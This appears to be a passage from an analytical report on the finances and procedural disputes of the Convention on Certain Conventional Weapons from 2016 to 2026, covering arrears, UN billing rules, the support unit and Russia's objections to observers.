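Brazil did not deny owing the money. In the summer of 2016, Brazilian officials indicated publicly and privately that funds for the Biological Weapons Convention were on the way. The UN's tables showed no reduction in Brazil's debt to that convention between October 2016 and February 2017. In the spring, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, raised the matter with Brazilian officials on Twitter. Benoni Belli, a policy planner at Brazil's foreign ministry, replied that "other payments will be made this year".

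In the quoted reply, Belli gives no reason for the debt. Zanders points out that Brazil's arrears to the Biological Weapons Convention went back a decade and a half and covered years of strong growth. Brazil's recession at the time might therefore explain only a missed year or two. Brazil had also fallen behind on its payments to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

Brazil does not seem to have been trying to sabotage the talks either. By November 2017 it was among 22 states that supported a ban on autonomous weapons, as did the campaigners who were criticising it. At the Review Conference it had joined a group statement that Switzerland delivered in the committee on new protocols. If Brazil had wanted to stop the expert group, it could simply have objected in December 2016. Even Russia, which openly opposed creating the group, let the decision pass. Most likely, paying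 small bills from arms treaties was a low priority somewhere in the Brazilian government.

Brazil and Venezuela were among eighteen delegations that spoke when the Annual Meeting discussed finances in November 2017. UNODA's report of the meeting names both but does not record their arguments. Eleven months earlier, only three governments had spoken on the subject.

### Debtors or accounting rules?

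The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed the governments that had not paid, "most notably Brazil". Davis and Verbruggen, writing in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), blamed both the debts and the UN's demand for payment in advance. Zanders spent much of his first post complaining about Umoja, but concluded that paying was still each government's responsibility.

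SIPRI's version fits the dates better. Brazil had stopped paying the CCW by 2011, but its debt did not cause a crisis for five years. The meetings were threatened only when the UN began to enforce its rule that they be paid for in advance. The campaigners were right that no meetings would have been cancelled if everyone had paid. But some governments will always pay late, and if that can stop a treaty's meetings, the treaty's design is partly at fault.

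But it would be unfair to blame the UN for the change, because under the old practice it was lending money to treaties that some of its own members had not joined, against its own rules and with no guarantee of repayment. Stricter accounting ended this support, which the parties had never formally requested but had come to depend on. It also made the debts visible. Zanders credits Umoja with making it possible to set out in detail who owed what, and campaigners could use the monthly tables to name a debtor in their press releases.

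Under both explanations, the parties themselves bear little of the blame. But they knew in December 2016 that the money might not arrive, and their main precaution was to set a second set of dates. Richer members could have covered the gap with voluntary payments, as some later did through the Working Capital Fund. They may have hesitated because paying another state's bill makes it easier for that state to keep not paying.

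The parties could also have held cheaper meetings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots challenged them to save money without cancelling key sessions, and the members of the mine-ban treaty did this under the same UN rules when they too ran short of money. At three annual meetings in a row, starting in 2016, they cut the number of days and translated documents into fewer languages. The cuts were unpopular, and the president's 2019 paper calls them "unfortunate", but the meetings took place. In November 2017 the CCW parties agreed that their chair could propose similar cuts when money ran short.

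## 2017 to 2021: new financial rules and what they changed

In November 2017, the parties adopted eighteen financial measures, the last of which allows a meeting to be scaled down. According to UNODA's report of the November meeting, the measures cover the Convention, its protocols, any expert groups and the support unit's costs. The parties had Ambassador Rowland's report on Umoja to consider. In the debate, France spoke for twelve governments, including large contributors such as Germany, Japan and Britain.

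The most important measures are meant to get bills sent and paid earlier. In effect, the parties treated the 2017 crisis as a problem of late billing and late payment. They did much less about governments that don't pay at all.

### Earlier bills

Under the new measures, the secretariat submits an operational budget for the next year and a preliminary budget for the year after at least ten days before each Annual Meeting. The UN can then bill governments from the preliminary budget without waiting for another meeting. It sends a second invoice if the final budget is higher, but doesn't reduce the first if the final budget is lower.

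The UN must send invoices by 31 December, or within 30 days of the budget's adoption if that is later. In 2017 it sent the Biological Weapons Convention's invoices in mid-February, so a similar treaty's invoices would go out about six weeks earlier under this rule.

The UN also has to close each year's accounts within twelve months and report the meetings' actual costs. If a state is due a credit for unspent money, the UN first applies it to whatever the state still owes from earlier years.

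Several measures restrain spending. Meetings became nearly paperless. If the chair thinks a decision would be expensive, the secretariat must estimate its cost before the parties decide. Spending above the budget requires the parties' approval and enough cash in the account.

The UN's monthly payment figures must now appear on the Convention's website, and the chair must draw attention to them at organisational meetings. Apart from the invoices, this publicity was the main pressure the member states agreed to put on late payers.

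### The 90-day rule on the 2018 calendar

In 2016 the parties acknowledged that the UN needed its money 90 days before a meeting. In 2017 they adopted their own rule that a meeting can't go ahead as planned unless its full budget is in the account at least 90 days beforehand.

The same report set the dates for 2018 under this rule. The parties adopted the 2018 budget on 24 November 2017, so the deadline for invoices was 31 December.

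| Meeting in 2018 | Opening date | Money due 90 days earlier | Days to pay if invoiced on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, planned first session | 9 April | 9 January | 9 |
| Experts under Amended Protocol II | 11 June | 13 March | 72 |
| Expert group, August session | 27 August | 29 May | 149 |
| Annual Meeting | 21 November | 23 August | 235 |

Most finance ministries cannot process a bill in nine days, particularly in early January. The parties seem to have known this, because they made the April session conditional on the money arriving by 1 February, 67 days before the meeting. They therefore relaxed the 90-day rule in the same document that introduced it. They also named August as an alternative date for the first session and November for the second.

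A preliminary budget would have solved most of this problem, but the parties had none for 2018. The first one they adopted was for 2019, so that was the first year in which the UN could send bills well in advance. Even then, the rule favoured meetings late in the year, as the timing of payments had in 2017.

### Cheaper meetings

If the money isn't available 90 days before a meeting, the chair can propose a shorter meeting, informal sessions or less interpretation. The parties allowed this only in exceptional cases, to avoid postponing or cancelling the meeting, and they must approve the chair's proposal. Since they decide by consensus, a government that would rather not hold the meeting can presumably block the proposal.

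The savings depend heavily on what the chair cuts. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2023 Group of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2022) estimated that a small meeting under Amended Protocol II would cost 33,100 dollars for a day and a half and 33,400 dollars for two days. Dropping half a day saves only 300 dollars, or about 1 percent, because interpretation and meeting staff cost 26,300 dollars either way. Interpretation is probably the largest part of that sum, so a chair who needs large savings has to remove interpreters or whole days.

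In 2018, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention replaced one formal day of their annual meeting with an informal day without interpretation. The smaller room led to a livelier discussion, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's daily report (BWPP, 2018), but the change put delegates who needed interpretation at a disadvantage, whether or not their governments had paid their contributions. In the corridors, some delegates called the day a clear reason to settle the treaty's finances.

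### Two years in arrears

A party that stops paying faces almost no consequences under the 2017 measures. One measure concerns parties whose debts equal or exceed their bills for the past two full years. If such a party "finds itself unable to pay", the other parties encourage it to seek help from the UN's finance service in Geneva and to inform the chair. On a strict reading, the measure doesn't apply to a government that could pay but chooses not to.

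The two-year threshold closely follows Article 19 of the UN Charter, but the CCW parties did not adopt that article's penalty. Under Article 19, a UN member that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it can't pay for reasons beyond its control.

Because the CCW decides by consensus instead of voting, the nearest equivalent to the Charter's penalty would be to suspend a debtor's right to object, so that the chair could declare consensus over its protest. This would be much harsher than taking away one of 193 votes at the UN, because the debtor could no longer block a new protocol, a budget or the choice of a chair.

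Such a rule would probably bring in some money, but mostly from governments that value their power to block decisions. A large country determined to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons would pay a few tens of thousands of dollars a year to keep that power. A government like Brazil's in 2017, which supported the talks but did not pay, would have less reason to do so. The parties would also have to adopt the rule by consensus, so any debtor could block it.

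Penalties for arrears are also difficult to apply to a major power, as the General Assembly's record shows. In 1964 the Soviet Union, which had refused to pay for certain peacekeeping missions, was past the two-year limit. The Assembly worked by consensus and held almost no votes for nearly an entire session, so that governments could avoid deciding whether to enforce Article 19.

A treaty that decides by consensus could more easily impose smaller penalties, such as barring debtors from chairing meetings. In the Biological Weapons Convention in 2018, the United States opposed Venezuela's nomination as vice-chair, citing the country's arrears and domestic politics (Reaching Critical Will, 2018). The long argument that followed took time away from the meeting's subject. A written rule on arrears might at least have kept the debt separate from the political dispute.

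The CCW parties went slightly further in November 2019. According to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), a party two years behind on its payments must now explain why to the Annual Meeting, and the others encourage it to discuss a multi-year payment plan with the chair. Explaining this in front of other governments is embarrassing, but the debtor keeps all its rights.

Two weeks earlier, the chairs of four disarmament treaties had made a joint statement to the First Committee. They said, "As long as there are arrears, the financial problems will persist", and called for specific measures against non-payment.

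### The support unit loses its staff

In 2017 some of the parties' meetings were cancelled, but the support unit kept its two officers. Over the next two years the expert group met, while the unit struggled to keep any staff.

The parties had seen a risk to the unit in 2017, when they asked the next chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, to look for further ways to stabilise the unit. Kārkliņš presented a report in November 2018 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*, 2018), and the parties discussed it under two agenda items. Fourteen governments made national statements on finances, but only Russia, the United States, Britain and Switzerland made them on the unit (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*, 2018).

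The parties took note of the report, adopted several clarifications and asked the following year's chair to continue the work. They also asked UNODA to provide temporary staff for the unit in 2019 if there was enough money, but made no commitment beyond that year. The request suggests that the unit's two posts were not both securely filled.

The regular contracts in the CCW's support unit (ISU) had probably lapsed, most likely in 2018, and temporary UN staff were probably doing its work by December 2019. According to BWPP's *The 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019), the CCW had by then "lost its ISU owing to financial reasons". This probably overstates what happened, because the parties had not abolished the unit. A few weeks earlier, they had thanked it for its work that year and asked it to keep reporting.

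Meetings and salaries competed for the same contributions when money was short. In 2019 some governments wanted to fund the unit's contracts first, but the parties agreed only that the next chair would consult them and the UN about priorities in March 2020.

### A reserve for salaries

At the same 2019 meeting, the parties created the Working Capital Fund. A year earlier, the Biological Weapons Convention had set up a similar fund, which held about 275,000 dollars by late November 2019 and, according to BWPP, had made that convention more stable.

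The CCW fund works like a small overdraft for salaries:

1. Parties make voluntary payments, which they can't withdraw unless they close the fund. Only parties to the Convention may contribute.
2. If the year's contributions are late, the UN draws on the fund to pay for the support unit's staff contracts.
3. As soon as contributions arrive, the UN repays the fund from them.

The parties aimed for a reserve fund equal to at least one year of the unit's staff costs. The UN can't draw more from the fund in a year than it can reasonably expect to collect, based on the average collection rate over the previous three years. The fund can't cover arrears, and any interest stays in it.

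These limits protect the donors. If the UN could use the fund to cover old debts, donors would be paying other governments' bills, perhaps permanently. Because the money is a short-term loan, donors get it back as soon as other governments pay.

But they also make the fund less useful. It can pay a salary in February while the UN waits for contributions, but it can't pay for an interpreter or a meeting room. A fund like this could have removed the threat to the two officers' contracts in spring 2017, but it would not have saved the expert group's August session. The fund was also slow to fill and held only about 40 percent of its target four years later.

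A second change in 2019 may have mattered more. The parties told the UN to keep each year's spending below the average share of contributions it had collected at the end of each of the previous three years. If governments had paid 85, 90 and 95 percent, the average would be 90. On a bill of 1.36 million dollars, the UN could then spend up to about 1.22 million. About 136,000 dollars of approved work would go undone, enough for four two-day meetings at the UN's later price of 33,400 dollars each.

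With this cap, the parties stopped planning as if everyone would pay. The UN no longer had to take on commitments it might be unable to fund. But a party that owed money could still shrink everyone's programme, even if the cuts came early in the year instead of as a sudden cancellation.

### The 2021 budget and the consolidated rules

Money was short again by September 2021, when the parties met to prepare the Sixth Review Conference. They might not be able to afford the conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Preparatory Committee struggles with substance and process* (2021). The conference opened as planned on 13 December and ran for its full five days, with Ambassador Yann Hwang of France as chair.

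At the conference, the parties approved a budget for 2023 to 2025 and another for 2026. The secretariat also submitted cost estimates for 2022, so the parties had figures for every year until the next Review Conference. UNODA lists all of these papers among the conference documents.

This let the UN plan much further ahead than the two-year budgets of 2017 had, but the parties still had to approve individual meetings. At the end of 2022, for example, the members of Amended Protocol II had to adopt the cost of their 2023 expert meeting again, although the Review Conference had already accepted it. The November 2025 Annual Meeting likewise had to adopt the cost of the 2026 preparatory talks, according to the United Nations' *Estimated Costs Preparatory Committee meeting for the 2026 Seventh Review Conference* (2025). A long budget therefore saves the parties negotiation over amounts, but they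 still need consensus each year.

The parties also combined their financial rules into one set of "consolidated" measures. The United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022) includes them in its third annex, followed by the 2009 decision that created the support unit.

The most useful addition was a contingency of 5 percent on top of the estimated costs. The day-and-a-half version of the expert meeting under Amended Protocol II, for example, costs 31,500 dollars and the contingency adds 1,600, so members are billed 33,100 dollars. The UN can then pay for the meeting even if 1,600 dollars, or 4.8 percent of the amount billed, never arrives.

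In the example of a 300,000-dollar meeting in 2017, Brazil's share was 3.9 percent. A 5 percent contingency would have covered Brazil's unpaid share for the year if few other governments had also failed to pay. It would fall far short of covering a missing contribution from the United States, which the UN scale assesses at 22 percent.

The parties that pay on time fund this contingency, in effect lending a little money to cover those that don't. If the UN doesn't need it, the parties that paid should get it back as a credit once the accounts close. This is a fairly cheap way to keep meetings running, and probably more realistic than another appeal to debtors.

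The UN still measures payments against the 90-day rule, but it no longer seems to enforce the rule as strictly as in 2017, when missing the deadline meant cancellation. UNODA's *Overview of financial situation* (2023) notes that the full funds for that year's Annual Meeting arrived only in October, "much later than 90 days before the meeting". All the year's meetings were still able to go ahead, which UNODA attributed to the contingency. However, it warned that one or more of the following year's meetings might have to be scaled back if governments kept paying late.

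### Did the repair work?

The expert group's calendar is a fair test of the new financial rules, because its sessions were the most prominent loss of 2017. But the number of meeting days can fall for reasons other than unpaid bills.

| Year | Expert-group days agreed | What happened | State of the finances | Main reason for fewer days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Only the five-day November session took place | Unpaid contributions forced cancellations | Money |
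| 2018 | 10 | The group met and reported to the Annual Meeting | Parties sought temporary staff for the support unit for the next year | None |
| 2019 | 7 | The group met and reported to the Annual Meeting | Parties capped spending and created the Working Capital Fund | Parties agreed on a shorter programme |
| 2020 | 10 | Covid-19 restrictions postponed all but three CCW meetings | Spending cap applied | Pandemic |
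| 2021 | 10 to 20 | All nine CCW meetings took place | In September, funds for the Review Conference were in doubt | None |

A lack of money clearly stopped the expert group only in 2017. This suggests that the new rules helped, though they were not the only reason. Some large debtors may have paid, as Brazil had promised to do. The UN also gained experience with Umoja, and fewer meetings took place in 2020, which must have reduced that year's costs.

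The seven days of talks on autonomous weapons in 2019 are harder to explain. A budget listed in UNODA (2018) for the November 2018 Annual Meeting was based on five days. The parties agreed on seven, written as "five plus two", which looks like a compromise between governments that wanted five days and others that wanted the usual ten. Cost may have been part of the argument, but nobody cancelled a session for lack of money.

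The closing debate of that 2018 meeting was difficult. Reaching Critical Will lists about 70 interventions during the adoption of the final report, 14 of them by Russia. These cannot all have been about the number of days. The parties also dropped their separate agenda item on incendiary weapons around this time, and several governments wanted it back the following year.

The parties had planned two five-day sessions of the expert group for June and August 2020, but Covid-19 disrupted the whole year's calendar. A larger reserve or earlier invoices would not have prevented this. SIPRI reports in its yearbook that all nine CCW meetings took place in 2021, when restrictions eased.

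Under the 2017 measures, the UN should have closed the 2018 accounts by the end of 2019, but it closed the accounts for 2018 to 2022 only after the parties adopted further financial measures at the end of 2022. It then found 2.1 million dollars in overpayments, about one and a half times the total bill for 2023.

Much of this money probably came from meetings that cost less than planned or did not take place, and from salaries the unit never had to pay. So the parties may have paid in more than the CCW spent during some of the years when it seemed to be running out of cash. The surplus would not necessarily have helped in September 2021, because unspent money from earlier years belonged to the governments that had paid it, and part of the surplus arose later. But if the UN had closed the accounts on time, governments could have used the credits to pay their bills or given some of the money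 to the Working Capital Fund.

Most of the old debts were gone by October 2023. Governments still owed 173,000 dollars for all years before 2023, about an eighth of the 2023 bill. Some of the reduction may have come from credits applied to old debts rather than new payments.

By the end of 2021, the CCW was better protected against one or two missing contributions than in 2017, but it had no comparable protection against a government that used its right to object. Even with a full calendar of meetings in 2021, a handful of states "once again obstructed advances in most of the CCW agenda", according to SIPRI.

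## 2022 to 2025: procedural disputes and a one-day Annual Meeting

The CCW's finances were in reasonable order by 2025. By 31 August, governments had paid 91.4 percent of the $1,362,200 billed for the year, according to the support unit's 2025 report to the parties. The parties' Annual Meeting ten weeks later lasted 31 minutes.

Lack of money does not explain why the Annual Meeting lasted one day. Since 2023 Russia had refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless other governments accepted limits on what observers could do. By September 2025 three regional groups had told the support unit that they couldn't find anyone to chair the meeting.

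### A year's work for two officers

Both of the support unit's posts were filled in 2025, one at grade P-4 and one at P-3, which are middle grades for UN professional staff. The Working Capital Fund held $407,504. UNODA estimated that the two posts would cost $620,900 in 2026, so the fund could pay both officers for almost eight months, short of the full year the parties had aimed for.

The main financial weakness was unpaid bills from earlier years. Governments owed 169,049 dollars for 2024 and earlier, hardly less than the equivalent 173,000 dollars in October 2023, although the debtors may have changed. They also owed 117,469 dollars of the 2025 bill, or 8.6 percent, which is more than the 5 percent contingency can cover. But four months of the year remained, and every meeting planned up to mid-September took place.

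Between mid-September 2024 and mid-September 2025, the two officers supported 18 days of meetings: five days in November 2024, ten days of expert group sessions and three days of expert meetings under the two protocols. They did most of their work outside those days. They helped the expert group's chair with working papers and organised four informal consultations between the group's sessions. They also found specialists to speak at the protocol meetings and helped the chair of the 2024 Annual Meeting draft the UN General Assembly's resolution on the CCW.

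They also helped choose the delegates whose travel the sponsorship programme pays for, and briefed them twice. They worked with UN finance staff on the 2026 invoices, wrote to states that had not joined the protocols, and explained the treaty to new diplomats, UN fellows and visiting students.

Some of this seems to have worked. In 2025, 59 members of Protocol V submitted their annual reports, the highest number ever, according to Australia's *Working paper* (2025). That is about 60 percent, up from 47 percent two years earlier. The unit can do this work whether or not the parties manage to hold a formal debate, which from 2023 they mostly did not.

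### Russia's case on observers

Observers attend CCW meetings but have no say in the decisions. They include states outside the treaty, UN agencies, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations. Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure sets out what the organisations may do. The rules come from the 2016 Review Conference, and each Annual Meeting has to confirm them before it starts work.

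In 2022 the parties still held an ordinary general debate on the first day, although Russia and Cuba raised points of order during it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*. In 2023 Russia refused to confirm the rules.

Vorontsov (2025), a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, explained the refusal in *Рабочий документ*, a statement to that year's Protocol V conference. He called chapter 10 extremely unspecific. Russia reads it as giving outside organisations no automatic right to speak in official plenary sessions. He said these organisations should contribute expertise and not politicise the discussion.

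Russia was ready to confirm the rules on certain terms. An organisation could sit in on official sessions and submit papers. It could speak once, informally, in a separate segment after governments had finished all the substantive items, and it would have to avoid politics. If a meeting ignored these terms, its confirmation of the rules would lapse and the parties would have to decide again. Vorontsov argued that the arrangement would also save time.

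Russia's point about time is weak, because the dispute itself took up the first day of the Annual Meeting in both 2023 and 2024. Its argument from the rules of procedure is stronger. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), an earlier version of the rules, let non-governmental organisations attend public meetings and submit papers. They could speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved, and only on subjects in which they had special competence. If the 2016 rules kept this wording, these organisations have no automatic right to speak.

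But the same draft let the ICRC, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations take part as observers in the "deliberations" without any such approval. In 2023 Russia wanted all observers, including the ICRC, to speak only informally. Its 2025 terms expressly covered regional intergovernmental organisations, which would include the European Union. On the draft's wording, Russia was asking for a new restriction on these bodies, and vagueness in the rules doesn't justify it.

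### The replies to Russia

Several governments answered Russia in November 2024. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Austria saw no need for new limits because any party can already raise a point of order if a speaker becomes too political. Austria compared Russia's terms to a "very wide safety net" for a very specific problem. Austria and Ireland also said the parties were there to confirm the rules, not to discuss them again.

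Germany asked whether an Annual Meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily, since this would come close to amending them. The 2006 draft supports Germany's doubt because it lets only the Review Conference amend the rules, on a recommendation from that conference's steering committee. Niger is affected by the weapons in question, and its delegate had hoped to discuss them instead of the rules.

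Austria's remedy is practical because, under the 2006 draft, the chair rules on a point of order at once, and the ruling stands unless the meeting overturns it. This would probably not reassure Russia. If the chair sided with the observer, Russia would need the meeting's agreement to reverse the ruling, and most of the governments that spoke opposed Russia.

In 2024, Australia submitted a paper on the value of observers on behalf of 54 states, including the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*. A year later, Australia's *Working paper* (2025) on the same subject had 50 sponsors, not including the United States. The later paper defends the full participation of observers as "longstanding established practice". More than half of the parties, including every African one, signed neither paper. The dispute is therefore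 less lopsided than the list of speakers suggests, though the parties that didn't sign don't necessarily agree with Russia.

### Two Annual Meetings in informal mode

The chair in 2023, Ambassador Federico Villegas of Argentina, spent all of 15 November looking for a compromise, but Russia accepted none of his proposals, according to Varella and Acheson's *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). The parties therefore met in informal mode, with delegates speaking in the usual room but outside the official proceedings. They had used this mode before for parts of meetings, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls its use for a whole meeting unprecedented.

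Observers could speak informally, and the ICRC did so on the second day, according to ICRC (2023). On the third day, observers had to leave while governments discussed the draft report and the expert group's new mandate, which would set the subject of the talks on autonomous weapons for the next three years.

The 2024 meeting went much the same way. After several hours of closed consultations, the chair reported that there was no agreement on the rules, and the parties continued informally. They then spent much of the last day arguing about how the final report should describe this. Russia wanted the report to say that the parties had decided to continue informally, while most speakers called the informal format a practical arrangement that the chair had proposed.

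Yet the parties kept taking decisions, even without agreed rules.

| Meeting | What the parties could not agree on | What they adopted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Meeting, 2023 | Rules of procedure | The expert group's mandate, and costs and dates for 2024 |
| Annual Meeting, 2024 | Rules of procedure | Dates for 2025 |
| Protocol V conference, 2025 | Agenda and rules of procedure | Costs for 2026 and the agenda for the next conference |
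| Annual Meeting, 2025 | A chair, until October | Costs and dates for 2026 |

This is possible because a proposal that nobody opposes can pass without agreed rules of procedure. Russia could have blocked the budgets and the calendar, but let them through. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2024) welcomed the financial rules of 2021 and thanked the support unit, while insisting that the parties approve all spending. Russia objects to some of the people who speak at the meetings, but it does not appear to want the institution to collapse.

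The procedural disputes disrupted discussion more than administration. The Protocol V conference of November 2025 did not consider the report of its experts' September meeting, which, according to the conference's final document, "has no official status". In 2024 France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States regretted that the conferences under both protocols had included no substantive discussion.

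### What informal mode costs

In 2024 the parties agreed to work without UN Web TV, the UN's video service, but with "all other standard conferences services". Delegates therefore still had interpretation, and the parties paid for most of the services of a formal meeting.

The record of what governments said suffered more. The 2006 draft rules required summary records of plenary meetings in all six official languages, as well as sound recordings. Such summary records show which delegate said what in the 2009 debate on creating the support unit. But the 2016 Review Conference suspended rule 43 when it adopted its rules, according to its final document. In the 2006 draft, rule 43 covers records. If the numbering stayed the same, the parties had already given up written records in 2016, at least for that conference, and video had become the main way to check what a government said.

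Some video of the 2023 meeting is available. UN Web TV's *5th Meeting, 2023 Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (CCW)* (2023) has an hour and 42 minutes of a session on the final report. For the rest, outsiders depend on statements that delegations choose to publish and on notes by campaigners, who have strong views and weren't in the room for the most important part.

Governments partly made up for this by submitting their statements as working papers. The 2023 meeting received 16 and the 2024 meeting at least 42. The 2025 meeting, which had no debate, received 19. The UN interprets speeches into six languages, but it published 15 of the 2025 papers only in English and two only in Spanish. Russia's paper appeared in Russian and English, and China's in Chinese and English. A delegate from French-speaking Africa could have followed a debate in French, but none of the 2025 papers was available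 in French.

Informal mode can also hide who is responsible for a weak text. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* describes a session of the expert group with no streaming, no recording and no campaigners in the room, in which military powers removed the useful content from a draft report. The chair returned to formal mode at 5.50 pm, ten minutes before the official end of the day. Without a recording, it is hard for either the campaigners or the governments they blame to show whether such an account is accurate.

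Private talks let delegates test a compromise without committing their governments, and most negotiations need some time behind closed doors. Even the 2006 draft allowed closed sessions to negotiate proposals. In 2023 and 2024, however, the parties used informal mode because they had no other way to continue, not because it suited the subject.

### A chair with conditions

In November 2024 the parties decided that the next chair should come from the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest of the groups that take turns providing one. By September 2025 the movement still had no candidate. According to the final report published by UNODA, the coordinators of the Western and Eastern European groups told the support unit that they had none either.

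On 17 October the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Ambassador Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, Uganda's deputy representative in Geneva. The nomination came with the conditions that the meeting would last one day instead of three, there would be no general debate, and the parties would only take the decisions needed to keep the CCW running in 2026. Governments could submit their views in writing. The parties accepted the chair and the conditions through the silence procedure.

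The meeting was originally planned as a normal one. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2025) includes a general exchange of views, an update from the expert group's chair, finances, the support unit and efforts to attract new members. Representatives of 85 parties came to Geneva on 12 November. According to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), they went straight to the draft final report and finished after 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists only the chair and the United States as speakers.

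The parties used the short meeting to set the 2026 calendar and its costs, as the chair had promised. But the head of the support unit is supposed to answer to the Annual Meeting, and the parties had no time at this one to ask about the unit's work or the unpaid bills. They also received no update on the autonomous weapons talks, a year before the mandate for those talks ended.

Australia's delegation regretted that the meeting was shortened and blamed "obstructionist tactics" for it, without naming Russia. Varella also thinks the disputes explain why so few governments want to chair, since a chair may spend most of the meeting arguing about whether it can begin. Kafeero's conditions support this, because a meeting without debate did not have to decide when observers could speak.

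In November 2025 the Eastern European group gave up its right to name the president of the 2026 Review Conference, so the parties had to search for one again. The Non-Aligned Movement had also given up its turn in 2023, before the first Annual Meeting broke down over observers, and the Western group had nominated Villegas instead, according to UNODA's report of that meeting.

### The UN's cash shortage

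The UN itself was short of cash in these years because some of its largest contributors paid their share of the regular budget late or only in part. In March 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 reform programme. At the end of the year, the General Assembly approved a smaller regular budget for 2026, with fewer posts.

CCW meetings have some protection from such cuts. Because the parties pay for them, cancelling a session would save nothing in the UN's regular budget. The expert group lost none of its 30 meeting days between 2024 and 2026, and the final reports of the 2023 and 2025 Annual Meetings mention no session lost to UN savings.

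The parties share a building with others, though, and its strict closing times make procedural disputes more disruptive. In 2023 they were still negotiating the expert group's mandate after hours when the lights reportedly went out in the meeting rooms under the UN's energy-saving measures. The United Nations' session timetable, *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2023), lists a session from 18:00 to 19:00 on the last day. The United Nations' *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2024) lists the final session of the next year's meeting from 18:05 to 18:13. Because UN interpreters normally work in three-hour sessions that end at 18:00, a meeting that loses its first day to procedure and runs late on its last may have to finish without them.

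Staff are harder to protect than meetings. Three UNODA officers staffed the Annual Meeting in both 2023 and 2025, and the support unit had no vacancies, so no staff losses were visible by then. But if the UN cut regular-budget posts in UNODA's Geneva Branch, the unit's two officers would have to do more of their own administration or wait longer for others to do it.

### What a larger secretariat could have changed

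More staff would have helped with some of this. They could have started looking for a chair in the spring instead of learning in September that three groups had no candidate. They could also have promised a small mission like Uganda's more help with drafting and consultations. But the Western group couldn't find a candidate either, and its members include some of the best-staffed missions in Geneva, so workload was probably not the main deterrent.

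A legal officer could have compiled a history of which observers spoke at CCW meetings, when, and with whose permission. This would have taken little work and been useful, since one side says the rules are vague and the other relies on established practice. The history might have separated non-governmental organisations, for which Russia has a plausible reading of the text, from the ICRC and the European Union, for which its case is weaker. The parties could then have confirmed the rules with a narrower understanding about non-governmental speakers. However, there is little sign that Russia wanted such a bargain. It rejected every proposal from the chair in 2023 and had not changed its position two years later. It has taken a similar line in the Biological Weapons Convention.

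With more money, the parties could also pay for written records and evening interpretation. More money would not restore the video coverage, because they gave that up as part of the agreement to continue informally.

Even a larger secretariat could not have confirmed the rules over Russia's objection. Giving the secretariat that power would mean abandoning consensus on procedure, and Russia would have to agree to this first. At present each Annual Meeting must confirm the rules again, so a government that dislikes them can block them by withholding its consent. The parties could instead keep the rules in force until they amend them, and that government would then need everyone else's agreement to change them.

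The expert group already has something close to this. Its mandate applies the rules of the 2021 Review Conference to the group, so an Annual Meeting doesn't need to confirm them. This provision doesn't prevent every dispute, since Russia has also asked for observers to leave the group's informal sessions. But the parties adopted the mandate by consensus on 17 November 2023, two days after Russia had refused to confirm the rules for that same meeting.

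## The five-year Review Conferences, up to November 2026

The expert group's 2023 mandate ended with a report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, so governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons focused on that conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told them that the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC considered it the clearest path to negotiations. The conference met on schedule, five years after the sixth, although the 1980 treaty does not require a five-year interval.

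### From one request to a five-year habit

Under a separate rule in Article 8, any one party can ask the Secretary-General to convene a review of the Convention and its protocols if ten years pass after the Convention takes effect without a conference on an amendment or a new protocol.

The ten years ended in December 1993. France had asked for a review earlier that year, mainly because of landmines, and government experts prepared it in four sessions. The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, and within three weeks the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind. They could not agree on mines, so they met again in Geneva in January and April 1996 and adopted Amended Protocol II on 3 May.

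Article 8 let this first conference consider whether to allow another review after a similar wait. The parties wanted one sooner. The United Nations final document of 2016 quotes their decisions. In 1996 they agreed to hold conferences "more frequently" and to consider a five-year interval. In 2001 they set the next conference for five years after that year's amendment took effect, but no later than 2006. The amendment took effect only in 2004, so without the 2006 limit the parties could have waited until 2009. Later conferences agreed only to continue "on a regular basis".

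The five-year interval is therefore a habit, and the parties have to agree on each date by consensus.

| Conference | Dates | Main result | Decision about institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September–October 1995, January and April–May 1996 | Protocol IV on blinding lasers; Amended Protocol II on mines | Later conferences to be more frequent, possibly every five years |
| Second | 11–21 December 2001 | Extension of the Convention to conflicts inside a single state | A meeting of the parties in 2002, which became the Annual Meeting; next review by 2006 |
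| Third | 7–17 November 2006 | Yearly compliance reports; plan to recruit new members | Sponsorship programme for delegates |
| Fourth | 14–25 November 2011 | No agreement on a protocol on cluster munitions | Reviews to continue regularly |
| Fifth | 12–16 December 2016 | Formal expert group on autonomous weapons | Finances on every Annual Meeting's agenda; summary records for final sessions only |
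| Sixth | 13–17 December 2021 | Expert group continued without a mandate to negotiate | Consolidated financial measures; budgets to 2026 |
| Seventh | 16–21 November 2026 | Expert group to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal force | One more post in the support unit |

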